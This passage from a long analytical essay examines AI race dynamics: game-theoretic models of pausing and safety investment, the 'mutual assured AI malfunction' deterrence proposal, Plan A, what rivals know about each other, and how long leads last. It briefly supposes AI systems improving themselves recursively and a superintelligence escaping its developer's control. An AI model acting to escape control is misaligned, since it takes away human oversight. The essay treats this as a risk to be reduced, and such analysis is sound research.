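In the earlier example, a follower with a gap of 0.1 faces a front-runner that pauses. If the follower thinks racing carries a 15 percent risk of disaster, it joins the pause when C is at least 2.8. C must be at least 10.4 if it thinks the risk is 5 percent, and at least about 56 if it thinks the risk is 1 percent. Roussel and colleagues mention that median forecasts of human extinction from AI are often around 5 percent. Someone who accepts that figure and discounts the lesser catastrophes would need to consider extinction many times worse than defeat to join the pause.

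One sceptic can be enough to start a race. Suppose the front-runner sets C at 4 and the follower sets it at 1. The follower races whatever happens, and the front-runner, knowing this, does better to race too. If the front-runner instead sets C at 5, it pauses whatever the follower does. The chance of disaster then falls from 15 to 9 percent, but the sceptical follower now has a 62 percent chance of winning.

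The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model are in a worse position. If two firms are level and one thinks the hazard is only 3 percent, that firm races and sets the frontier. The other can't lower the risk by slowing down, so it races too, however high it thinks the hazard is.

Firms may even race to disaster just because they doubt each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, each firm thinks its rival might be a type that never stops. If both think this is likely enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when neither firm is that type. With moderate trust, the firms may either stop immediately or race to disaster. Only high trust makes it unlikely in every equilibrium that two firms willing to stop will race forever.

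Roussel and colleagues argue that leaders are taking the danger more seriously. In 2023, more than 30,000 people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that year, 61 percent of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity. Twenty-eight countries, including China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park about catastrophic risks, and several governments set up AI safety institutes.

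This is good evidence that concern is growing, but weaker evidence that the people who would have to order a moratorium share it. The list also includes President Biden's executive order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Trump's remarks about winning and his opposition to slowing down suggest that he puts W near 1 and doesn't put C very high.

Leaders may also be wrong about their own interests. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) argues that going fast in AI isn't clearly good even for a selfish player, although the players say they are racing and act like it. She compares them to chess champions playing aggressively in what may not be a chess tournament. If she is right, better evidence of the danger could change what these players do even if their goals stay the same.

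Governments that consider defeat as bad as extinction would need much stronger evidence to join a pause. With C at 0 and a gap of 0.1, the front-runner would join only if it thought racing had at least a 21 percent chance of ending in disaster. The follower's threshold would be 57 percent.

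## The case that threats stop any lead from becoming decisive

A government that fears defeat as much as extinction has little reason of its own to join a pause, but a rival may be able to make it hold back by threatening its AI projects. Some analysts expect this to happen because they think a follower that sees the leader nearing a decisive advantage won't wait to find out how the leader uses it, so a very large lead makes an attack more likely.

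Katzke and Futerman treat the risk of attack as a reason not to race. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) try to turn that risk into a stable arrangement called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They named MAIM after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which a superpower that launched a nuclear attack could expect a devastating one in return.

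### What would set off an attack

Under MAIM, states threaten each other's AI projects instead of cities, with means ranging from covert interference with model training to physical damage to data centres. Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, but under MAIM the rival acts first, to stop a project it considers a threat to its survival. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

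They think the threat is believable because AI projects are easy to disrupt. The most advanced models need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer that tried to protect itself against all these risks would lose ground to its rivals.

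The trigger is a bid by one state for sole control of the most powerful AI. The clearest sign would be what Hendrycks and his co-authors call an intelligence recursion, meaning recursive self-improvement by AI systems working on their own. It could turn one country's small lead into an overwhelming one. If that country lost control of the resulting AI, its rivals would be in danger, and if it kept control, it might develop weapons that defeat nuclear deterrence. Assurances wouldn't help much, because Russia, for instance, would not rely on an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully. If every state expects rivals to disrupt such a project, none should gain by starting one.

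*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks this reasoning into three claims: China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence; it would therefore sabotage American projects or threaten to; and the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. If each claim is 80 percent likely given the ones before it, the threat works about 51 percent of the time. In another 36 percent of cases, China doesn't act and the American lead keeps growing. In the remaining 13 percent, China acts and the United States continues anyway.

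### Most dangerous where it is most useful

Aschenbrenner wants the leader to spend its lead on safety when AI systems take over AI research, but Hendrycks and his co-authors expect rivals to treat that handover as grounds for sabotage. A leader that paused for six months at that point would give its rival six months to attack. The rival might also be unable to tell a pause for safety work from preparations for the final push.

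The leader's caution may not reassure rivals that fear domination. A safer system is less likely to escape control, but these rivals may see a controllable superintelligence as the best possible tool for dominating them.

A simple calculation shows how the danger can grow with the lead. Let d be the chance that the leader's project ends in domination or disaster for the follower, and L the follower's loss if it does. Let q be the chance that an attack would stop the project, and K the cost of attacking, including any retaliation. The follower gains by attacking if

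q·d·L > K, or d > K/(q·L)

If L is 100, K is 20 and an attack has an even chance of working, the follower gains by attacking once d is above 40 percent. A larger lead raises d, so the leader could provoke an attack just by getting further ahead.

Some leads may be long enough for useful safety work but too short to provoke an attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors want the United States to stay competitive in AI. But the range of leads that meet both conditions shrinks as AI progress speeds up. If a lead of a few months could be decisive in superintelligence, as Aschenbrenner believes, a lead long enough for a six-month pause would already alarm the trailing rival.

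If the threats work, no state dares to let AI systems take over AI research. Leader and follower both spend longer below that level of automation, which gives them more time for safety work. This time comes from each side's ability to stop the other, so the leader doesn't get more of it by moving further ahead.

### Whether any lead would be decisive

The case for MAIM depends on states believing that superintelligence would give its owner overwhelming power. In a paper summarised in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), James Fearon doubts that it would, arguing that nuclear powers would remain vulnerable to each other's weapons even after AGI. If so, a follower with nuclear weapons would have less to fear from a large lead and less reason to attack.

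In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney also question whether one state could gain a decisive advantage, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the gap could grow much larger once one country had automated its research. The reply is fair, because today's gap is little guide to the gap after automation, but it makes the argument for MAIM depend on a forecast of very fast progress.

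In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, who works with the American research organisation RAND, expects slower and more uneven progress. He thinks superintelligence will come through many small steps and reach some fields long before others. New weapons and products would still take years to test and manufacture. There would then be no single moment when a lead became decisive, and a leader could use its lead for safety without provoking an attack.

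Mazarr accepts that what governments believe matters at least as much as what is true. He reports that Chinese experts so far mostly see a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. The current American lead therefore doesn't seem to be provoking the fear that MAIM relies on, though this could change quickly if one country made a sudden leap.

### Whether the threat would deter

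A threat of attack deters only if the other side thinks the attack could succeed. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argue that it couldn't, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja point to weak security and fragile supply chains as reasons an attack could succeed. A rival may not need to hit every data centre to delay a project, but a project spread over many sites could probably start again, so the delay might be short.

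Rehman and his co-authors also doubt that sabotage is much of a punishment, because a state loses its AI programme whether it gives the programme up or has it sabotaged. Suppose holding back is worth 3 to a state, winning alone is worth 10, and rivals sabotage nine out of ten attempts to win. If a sabotaged state is left with 3, racing is worth 3.7 on average, so the state should race. If it is left with 2, racing is worth 2.8 and holding back is slightly better.

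Deterrence therefore works only if a state that holds back keeps something it would lose if it were sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja try to meet this condition by limiting the threat to especially risky methods, so that a state could keep developing AI in safer ways. A state that raced anyway would have to spend resources protecting its projects, and rivals could take increasingly serious steps to slow it down. This answers the objection as long as both sides can tell the risky methods from the safer ones.

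Critics say threats can't stop a lead from becoming decisive, because MAIM has no clear red lines. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that "AGI" is too vague, but they think a huge fleet of AI systems building their successors without people would be a clear enough line. They also defend some ambiguity. American generals have suggested they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has brought down the American power grid.

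The comparison with the power grid is not very convincing. Everyone can see a national blackout, but outsiders can't easily see how much of a company's research is done by AI systems. That share may also rise gradually, and two governments could disagree about when it was too high.

Another critic, David Abecassis, thinks recursive self-improvement might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could respond. Mazarr adds that a state that reaches superintelligence before its rival attacks could then block the attack, which gives it a reason to hurry. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have the process taking months to years. They suggest that if it turned out to be faster, governments could agree on earlier red lines and use inspections to check compliance.

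### A hair trigger

The most serious objection is that MAIM could start the war it is supposed to prevent. Rehman and his co-authors warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other obsessively and may attack by mistake. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a rival's progress is harder to see than MAIM's proponents admit. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models a game between the United States and China. Both countries would grow most by cooperating, but in the dominant equilibrium each sabotages the other. Adding pre-emptive strikes makes the game less stable.

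Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They want rivals to discuss red lines, begin with mild measures and gradually move from spying to agreed inspections. China might indeed consider an attack even if no one had written a doctrine about it. But Hendrycks and Khoja also expect international norms to become more accepting of sabotage, which could make governments more willing to attack on weak evidence.

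Some of the RAND critics would rather make attacks less useful. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to pre-empt each other's AI progress. The United States would also keep up in AI, improve its intelligence about rivals, and protect and disperse its data centres. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly calls for a more resilient AI industry and defences against AI-enabled attacks, so that the United States can avoid disaster whether or not it wins the race.

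In the earlier calculation, protection that halves an attack's chance of success raises the follower's threshold from 40 to 80 percent. Reassurance that halves the follower's expected loss has the same effect. But protection takes time to build, and a rival may prefer to attack before the protection is in place.

Suppose the follower thinks d is equally likely to be 90 percent or zero, and expects to find out which soon. Attacking now is worth 2.5 (half of 45, minus 20). Waiting is worth 12.5, because the follower attacks only if the danger turns out to be real. But if the leader halves an attack's chance of success in the meantime, waiting is worth only 1.25, so the follower should attack now. This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's advice against protecting AI projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. Visibility also matters, because a follower that expects to learn nothing has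 no reason to wait.

### A deal with threats behind it

The AI Futures Project, whose risk estimate Gan used, has proposed a way to combine threats with cooperation. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the group wanted to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to the group's *AI 2040*, it would otherwise arrive in 2030. The group calls its scenario Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

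In the scenario, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of AI chips, find nearly all existing chips and move them into data centres that both can inspect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who contributed to the plan, argues that China might accept because it shares some American fears about AI and, being behind, would be better off with an enforced tie. Both countries would then raise a shared limit on AI capabilities, pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the most brilliant humans, and use AI systems of that level to work on alignment.

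Under Plan A, the threat is that each side could shut down the other's AI if the other broke the deal. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with the group's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, describes data centres in third countries and kill switches held by rivals, with no side having an overwhelming lead. The plan therefore gains time for safety by preventing any large lead, whereas Aschenbrenner and Anthropic want to gain time by creating one.

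The group estimates that a cheating country could hide about 1.5 percent of its existing chips and would then need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. The deal could therefore last a long time, but not indefinitely. Alexander notes that better chips and algorithms will eventually let people train dangerous AI on much smaller machines, and neither side would then know what to shut down.

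The deal might also make its own collapse more dangerous. Under Plan A, the two countries hold back software while computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that if the deal failed, the extra computing power would make an intelligence explosion much faster. Even a short head start could then be decisive, which would give each side a stronger reason to strike first.

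The review *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no step between a dispute and rivals destroying each other's computing power. This gap is serious because a government may hesitate to punish a small violation so drastically, and its rival may count on that. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that deliberately leaving data centres vulnerable can invite a pre-emptive strike. MAIM has the same weakness, but its proponents at least call for a series of milder responses first.

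### Why companies are different

Companies have no clear equivalent of these threats. A company can sue a competitor, hire away its staff or lobby for rules that would slow it down, but the government could prosecute a company that sabotaged a competitor's data centre. Companies also have less to fear from falling behind than states do. A large lead over domestic competitors therefore doesn't carry the same risk of attack.

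A foreign government may still treat the most advanced American company's lead as a lead for the United States. Hendrycks and Khoja write that most leading AI companies plan to automate AI research, and they quote Amodei's remark that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". The first company to automate AI research could expose its country to sabotage, including competitors that had held back. The threat of sabotage could restrain that company only if it feared an attack on its own data centres or if its government stopped it first.

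## What rivals know about each other

A developer can base its safety level only on the lead it thinks it has. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model with enmity of 0.5, a leader that is 0.4 ahead can choose a safety level of 0.8 and still win. If it wrongly believes that it is only 0.1 ahead, it chooses 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 20 to 80 percent for no benefit. Overestimating the lead does less harm. A leader that is 0.1 ahead but believes it is 0.4 ahead chooses 0.8, and a follower that knows the true gap wins with a safety level just under 0.7. The chance of disaster is then about 30 percent, compared with 80 percent if the leader had known its true lead.

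Overestimating a rival is therefore the more dangerous error here. Emery-Xu and colleagues credit an early version of *Safety Not Guaranteed* with a similar point, that a state that overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability. Accurate information would prevent the overestimate, but it could also reveal that the race really is close.

### When capabilities become public

Emery-Xu and his co-authors add luck to the 2013 race. They compare a race in which each state hides its capability with one in which both can see everything. They illustrate secrecy with the Soviet biological weapons programme, which operated in closed cities that most maps left out, and openness with the American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests of 1952 and 1953.

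Making capabilities public has two opposite effects. States that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close cut their precautions to get ahead. Which effect is larger depends partly on m, which measures how decisive a small advantage is. In the paper's main example (e = 0.9 and μ = 1.44), public knowledge is safer than private knowledge if m is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. At m = 6, a score advantage of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance of winning.

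At the same values of e and μ, the 2013 model gives a risk of about 49 percent whether capabilities are public or private, so any difference between the two in the example comes from luck alone. In an earlier draft, Emery, Park and Trager (*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2022) trace the 2013 result to two "extreme assumptions", that the best performer is certain to win and that only the winner can cause a disaster. Dropping the first assumption changes the ranking of public and private knowledge, while dropping the second makes the race more dangerous whatever the states know.

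Solving the public version for e = 0.9 shows why luck matters so much. These are the chances of disaster:

| | m = 5 (more luck) | m = 20 (less luck) |
|---|---|---|
| The states are level | 56% | 89% |
| The leader is 0.5 ahead | 41% | 54% |

More luck lowers the risk by 33 percentage points when the states are level, but by only 13 when one is well ahead. A state gains less by cutting its precautions when luck may still cost it the race, so learning that the race is close raises the risk less. When capabilities are private, the states can't tell a close race from a lopsided one, and their choices change more slowly as luck increases.

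A lead of 0.5 reduces the risk by 35 points when small advantages are decisive and by 15 when they aren't. So a lead reduces the risk most in the races where it is most dangerous for rivals to learn that they are level.

The value of m can also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the American government could forecast fairly well how long a bomb would take. Emery-Xu and his co-authors conclude that openness is safer early on, when nobody knows what will work, and secrecy is safer near the end. They also warn that hype can make a race seem more decisive than it is, which leads states to cut corners for an advantage they won't get.

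Emery-Xu and colleagues' advice about secrecy late in a race is hard to apply to AI, because the states in their model choose a safety level once and can't respond to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms hold back because each can see whether the other is doing the same, and a longer deployment lag makes holding back harder. Such secrecy would remove one temptation to cut corners, but would also make it harder for rivals to slow down together. Emery-Xu and colleagues list agreements to do so as a subject for later work.

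### A follower that knows it is losing

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model a race that unfolds over time. Each of two states has a knowledge level from 1 to 3 that rises at random, and both states can see both levels. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version is more likely to win the race but also to cause a disaster. A state that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology and can use it safely.

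In one of their examples, deploying the most powerful version carries an 11 percent chance of disaster at levels 1 and 2, while a version one level weaker carries a 1 percent chance. A follower at level 1 has no weaker version to fall back on. If deploying gives it a 3 percent chance of winning, and it will certainly lose if it waits, it gains by deploying when

0.03·e > 0.11·(1 − e)

This is true when enmity is above about 0.79, so a follower that bitter will gamble even though disaster is almost four times as likely as victory. If it catches up to level 2, it can deploy something equally powerful with a 1 percent chance of disaster, so the race may become safer when the leader loses its lead.

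A follower waits if it feels little enmity toward the leader, or if it is so far behind that even a gamble would almost certainly fail. A follower is dangerous when it is bitter and just close enough to have a chance of winning. The leader may then take more risks too, to finish the race before the follower's gamble causes a disaster. Extending a short lead over a bitter rival could therefore raise the risk at first, and lower it only once the rival has no realistic hope.

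A follower gambles because it can see that it is losing. Secrecy might therefore help, but a follower kept in the dark might also imagine that it is further behind than it is. Stafford and his co-authors don't model secrecy, though they do consider a world in which cyber-espionage makes secrets impossible to keep. In that world, bitter rivals at the same level would take fewer risks than if one were behind. However, weak followers could become strong enough to gamble, and a state with a temporary advantage would have a reason to use it before others copied it.

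### The German bomb

The American atomic bomb project began out of fear that Germany would build a bomb first. In the summer of 1942 Arthur Compton, who directed the research at Chicago, warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs in 1943. He had no intelligence about the German programme and assumed that German physicists knew as much as he did. They knew that a bomb was possible but thought building one would take far longer than the Americans expected. By the end of 1942, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, they had decided that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed, and Germany never organised one on an industrial scale.

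The Americans took about two years to find out that Germany had no atomic bomb. Makhijani, who interviewed veterans of the American bomb project, cites an official report from August 1943 warning that Germany might have a usable bomb first if the war went on too long. By the end of that year, British intelligence had concluded that the German work was going nowhere. Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the American project, replied in January 1944 that he could not treat this conclusion as final while any evidence pointed the other way. In November 1944, the head scientist of a mission that followed Allied troops into Europe concluded that Germany had no bomb. Groves was fully convinced only after Germany's defeat.

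Groves thought a German bomb would be so terrible that he had to assume the worst. In the 2013 model, assuming the worst isn't always the best policy, even for a leader that considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. Such a leader can choose a safety level equal to its lead and still win. Suppose the lead is either 0.4 or 0.1, and only the follower knows which. If the leader assumes the worst and chooses 0.1, it wins either way and gets a payoff of 0.1. If it chooses 0.4, it gets 0.4 when the lead is long and nothing when the lead is short. So it should choose 0.4 unless it thinks the short lead is more than 75 percent likely.

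Better information about Germany did not stop the American atomic bomb project. The physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned in late 1944, when he learned that Germany had given up. He had stayed until then because he "could not be sure that the Germans would not find a shortcut" (quoted in Underwood 2009, *Joseph Rotblat*). He seems to have been the only scientist to leave for this reason. By then the United States had spent enormous sums on the bomb and was still at war with Japan.

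Knowing that there was no German rival also gave the physicists little extra time for caution. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Calculations showed that this was very unlikely, but he and some of his colleagues worried about it until the first test in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. Information about a rival may have more effect before a project starts. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to support the research, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail.

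### The missile gap

In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev deliberately encouraged the United States to overestimate his arsenal. In October 1957 he claimed that Soviet factories were producing long-range missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of them as early as 1959. American politicians and officials began to talk of a "missile gap", and the United States hurried to build its own. In 1961 new intelligence showed that the Soviet Union had four such missiles, while the United States had about 40.

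According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Khrushchev hoped the Americans would think they were hopelessly behind and give up. But he couldn't prove his claims, and a state that suspects it is behind but doesn't know how far may take large risks to catch up. In a manuscript version of the article, they suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented the race by credibly revealing what it really had.

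The later numbers make this doubtful. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 long-range missiles, so it built almost all of them after learning that it had about ten times as many as the Soviet Union. The government may have planned some of these missiles while it still believed in the gap, but it didn't stop building when it learned the truth. In October 1961 an American official announced publicly that the United States was well ahead, and some accounts link the Soviet Union's humiliation to its decision to put missiles in Cuba the following year.

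The article uses three other cases to illustrate the model. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 made a close race public, and the United States reorganised its satellite programme and launched a satellite four months later. Most countries without nuclear weapons know how far behind they are, and have accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty instead of racing. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret and set off no race. This case fits poorly, because the article lists it under small gaps even though the United States and the Soviet Union had been making nuclear weapons for decades. Three cases chosen by the people who built the model can show that these reactions can happen, but not how common they are.

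States also underestimate their rivals, so the German bomb and the missile gap don't prove that overestimates are the norm. The United States underestimated Soviet progress on satellites before Sputnik, and it expected the Soviet Union to take about a decade to build an atomic bomb, when it took four years. Overestimates still carry the danger described in the model, and an AI developer that cannot see a rival's best work could easily make one.

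### What rivals can see in 2026

AI developers can learn a lot from each other's released models, which anyone can use and test. Companies also publish their models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Computing capacity is fairly visible too, since the largest data centres are hard to hide. A rival can estimate how many chips a developer has, but it can't easily tell how well the developer's algorithms use them, or how many are training a new model instead of serving customers.

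Internal models are much harder for rivals to study. A company finishes a model, tests it and may use it for its own research before outsiders can try it. Amodei has spoken of a four-month delay to Mythos, for example. A company can announce what an unreleased model does, but its rivals can't check the claim. If Chinese developers are now keeping their best models private, American companies may know less about Chinese progress than when they could download and study them.

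The gap between released models can differ greatly from the gap between internal ones:

internal gap = released gap + leader's deployment lag − follower's deployment lag

Suppose the leader releases a model and the follower releases an equally capable one six months later. If the leader held its model back for four months before release and the follower held its own back for one, the real gap is nine months. If the leader waited one month and the follower waited four, the real gap is three. The leader knows its own delay but has to guess the follower's, and if it guesses too high, it will think its lead is shorter than it is. When developers hold models back for longer, these guesses can be further off, and a leader could more easily overestimate its rival, as the US did in the missile gap.

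Companies in the same country probably know more about each other than governments do, because researchers change jobs and may know what a former employer was working on. Countries also learn about each other by spying, but not equally well. If Aschenbrenner was right in 2024 that China could easily steal from American companies, the Chinese government may have known more about the most advanced American AI than American companies knew about the most advanced Chinese AI. Spying can also shorten the lead it reveals. Emery-Xu and his co-authors note that Soviet spies probably brought the Soviet atomic bomb forward by a year or two. Releasing a model can likewise both reveal a lead and shorten it, since followers can train on the model's outputs.

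### How careful the rival is

A developer can know how capable a rival is and still know little about the rival's precautions. In the formula from *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a developer has more reason to cut corners when it thinks its rival is less careful. Two careful rivals that distrust each other could therefore make the race safer by showing what precautions they take, even if they revealed nothing about who was ahead.

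If the rival really is careless, the same information makes development less safe. Emery-Xu and colleagues extend their model to states that differ in how much they mind a disaster. They assume that autocracies mind less than democracies, on the grounds that democracies try harder to avoid casualties in war. In their model, a democracy takes fewer precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy, because it expects the autocracy to cut corners. The assumption about autocracies may not hold for AI, but the result applies to any rival with a reputation for carelessness, deserved or not.

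Outsiders can observe some of the care that goes into a released model. When American government testers compared DeepSeek's model with American ones, they could measure how often each complied with malicious requests, but they could not learn how DeepSeek guards its internal models or whether it would stop if one of them seemed dangerous. A company may also take precautions it has never published. Rivals could learn more from an outside evaluator with access to the company, if they believed the evaluator's reports.

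### How dangerous the technology is

Rivals can share evidence of danger without revealing who is ahead. Evidence that convinces a sceptic can have a large effect. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a follower that raises its estimate of the risk from 1 to 15 percent may join a pause it would otherwise have refused. But the evidence has to come from research on the technology itself, and some of that research may require models that only the leader has. A follower may also suspect that a leader's warning is an attempt to slow it down.

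Safety improvements can make a disaster more likely. In an example with low enmity (e = 0.3), Stafford and his co-authors find that both states always deploy their most powerful version if it carries less than about a 17 percent chance of disaster each time they use it. Between 17 and 20 percent the follower can wait, and above 20 percent the leader can too. Lowering the per-use risk from 21 to 16 percent would therefore increase the overall chance of disaster, because both states would start using a version they had previously avoided.

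One proposal is that researchers sometimes wait to share safety work until it reduces the risk substantially. This advice applies mainly to rivals that are still holding back their most powerful systems. If enmity is high and both states already deploy the most powerful version they have, safer methods can't lead them to deploy a more powerful one. A leader in that position can lower the risk by giving its safety research to the follower, even if the gap stays the same.

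## How long a lead lasts and when it has to be used

A leader can use its lead for safety only while the lead lasts, even if it knows exactly how far ahead it is. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines a language model's scores on many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that no model since has led for as long. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top place changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. The median model kept it for about seven weeks. After GPT-4, OpenAI's o1 kept it the longest, for just over three months.

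These figures are for models, so some of the 17 changes may be a company overtaking its own model. They also don't show how far ahead each model was. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as estimating in November 2026 that the gap between leading American companies seldom exceeds a few months, and that their lead over China seldom exceeds six to 12 months.

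Other estimates of the gap with China are similar. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts the gap at six to nine months. Epoch dates models by their public release. ChinaTalk would add about two months to the gap because Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their best models, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

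Open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months in the first part of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Many Chinese models are open, so the difference between four months and seven may come mostly from the periods covered. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests suggest. If Epoch's index has the same bias, open models are closer to eight months behind.

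Whether such leads are long enough depends on the precaution. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimates that safety laws would add 1 to 2 percent to the cost of training a model, which would reduce a tenfold American advantage in computing power to about 9.8-fold. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by IFP, a Washington think tank, that 16 times as much computing power is worth a lead of about 13 months, or a little over three months for each doubling. At that rate, the safety laws Alexander describes would shorten the American lead by about three days.

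Larger precautions need far more time. Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks, Aschenbrenner's pause would take six months, and Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. A company that is a few months ahead can wait six weeks and still be ahead. American companies could probably take six months without falling behind China if they all slowed down together. But no existing lead is long enough for a two-year delay, and only the top of Amodei's own range for the gap with China is long enough for a one-year delay.

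### How long a pause can last

A lead may allow a longer pause than its length suggests, because the follower may slow down too. As an illustration, suppose a leader stops when it is L months ahead, meaning that the follower would need L months at its present pace to draw level. If the follower keeps that pace, the leader can stop for L months. If a share k of the follower's pace depended on the leader's continued progress, the follower slows to 1 − k of its old pace, and the leader can stop for

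L/(1 − k) months

With L = 4 and k = 0.5, the pause can last eight months. The table gives the length in months for other values.

| Lead when the leader stops | k = 0 | k = 0.25 | k = 0.5 | k = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 | 2.7 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 months | 4 | 5.3 | 8 | 16 |
| 7 months | 7 | 9.3 | 14 | 28 |
| 12 months | 12 | 16 | 24 | 48 |

A leader four months ahead needs k to be at least two-thirds to get a full year, and a leader seven months ahead needs k to be about 0.42.

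The leader could also slow down without stopping, which is what Amodei means by pacing. Suppose it goes at half speed, again with L = 4 and k = 0.5. The follower slows to three-quarters of its old pace, so it gains a quarter of a month on the leader each month and catches up after 16 months. By then the leader has made eight months of progress, eight months less than it would have made at full speed. The delay is the same as if it had stopped completely, but safety researchers get steadily better models to study in the meantime.

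As scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, published gaps usually measure how long ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now. L in this formula is instead the time until the follower reaches the leader's present level, which has to be forecast. The two are equal if both developers move at the same steady speed. If a follower is six months behind and moves at half the leader's speed, it needs 12 months to reach that level.

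The formula may also overestimate how much time the leader has. A follower can keep learning from models the leader released before stopping, and it runs out of things to copy only when it has nearly caught up. If copying helps in proportion to the remaining gap, the leader in the first example has about five and a half months instead of eight.

### What copying is worth to a follower

Nobody has measured k. The closest evidence is an IFP estimate, reported by ChinaTalk, that China would trail by 13 months without distillation and that distillation cuts this by about 6.5 months. That is half of the lead, but k describes pace, so the estimate doesn't show that k is one half. Chinese developers could gain a fixed 6.5 months from copying and otherwise advance as fast as American ones.

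If American companies stop, Chinese developers could reach the American level after about 6.5 months by copying what already exists. They would then have nothing more advanced to copy, and their own research would reach that level only in month 13, so they might not pull ahead for about another six months. However, a follower that has caught up may find it easier to overtake the leader with a discovery of its own.

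The 6.5-month figure is also uncertain. Wang thinks the United States has about seven times as much computing power as China. By IFP's rule, that would give it a lead of only about nine months. With an actual gap of 6.5 months, copying would account for the difference of two or three months. ChinaTalk's author, by contrast, suspects that copying is worth slightly more than IFP estimates, because distillation is only one of the ways Chinese companies learn from American ones.

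Chinese AI companies distil a lot. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, cites Anthropic's report that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million interactions with its models. According to ChinaTalk, MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of those interactions and focused on getting AI to write software by itself, and a later campaign by Alibaba involved 151 million interactions. These numbers are evidence of how much the companies wanted the data, but only indirect evidence of how much it helped them.

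Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tries to estimate how well a company with a tenth of its rivals' computing power can keep up. Such a company can invent better methods, copy its rivals' methods, or train on the outputs of their models, which is called distillation. The essay finds no reason to expect companies with less computing power to invent faster, since experiments need chips, and argues that copied methods help both sides. Distillation is the most helpful of the three to the company with less computing power. It may reduce the computing power needed for a given level of capability severalfold, but probably not tenfold. It also works less well for small models. When researchers distilled DeepSeek's R1, the largest copy scored 73 percent on a mathematics competition, close to the original's 80 percent, while the smallest scored 29 percent.

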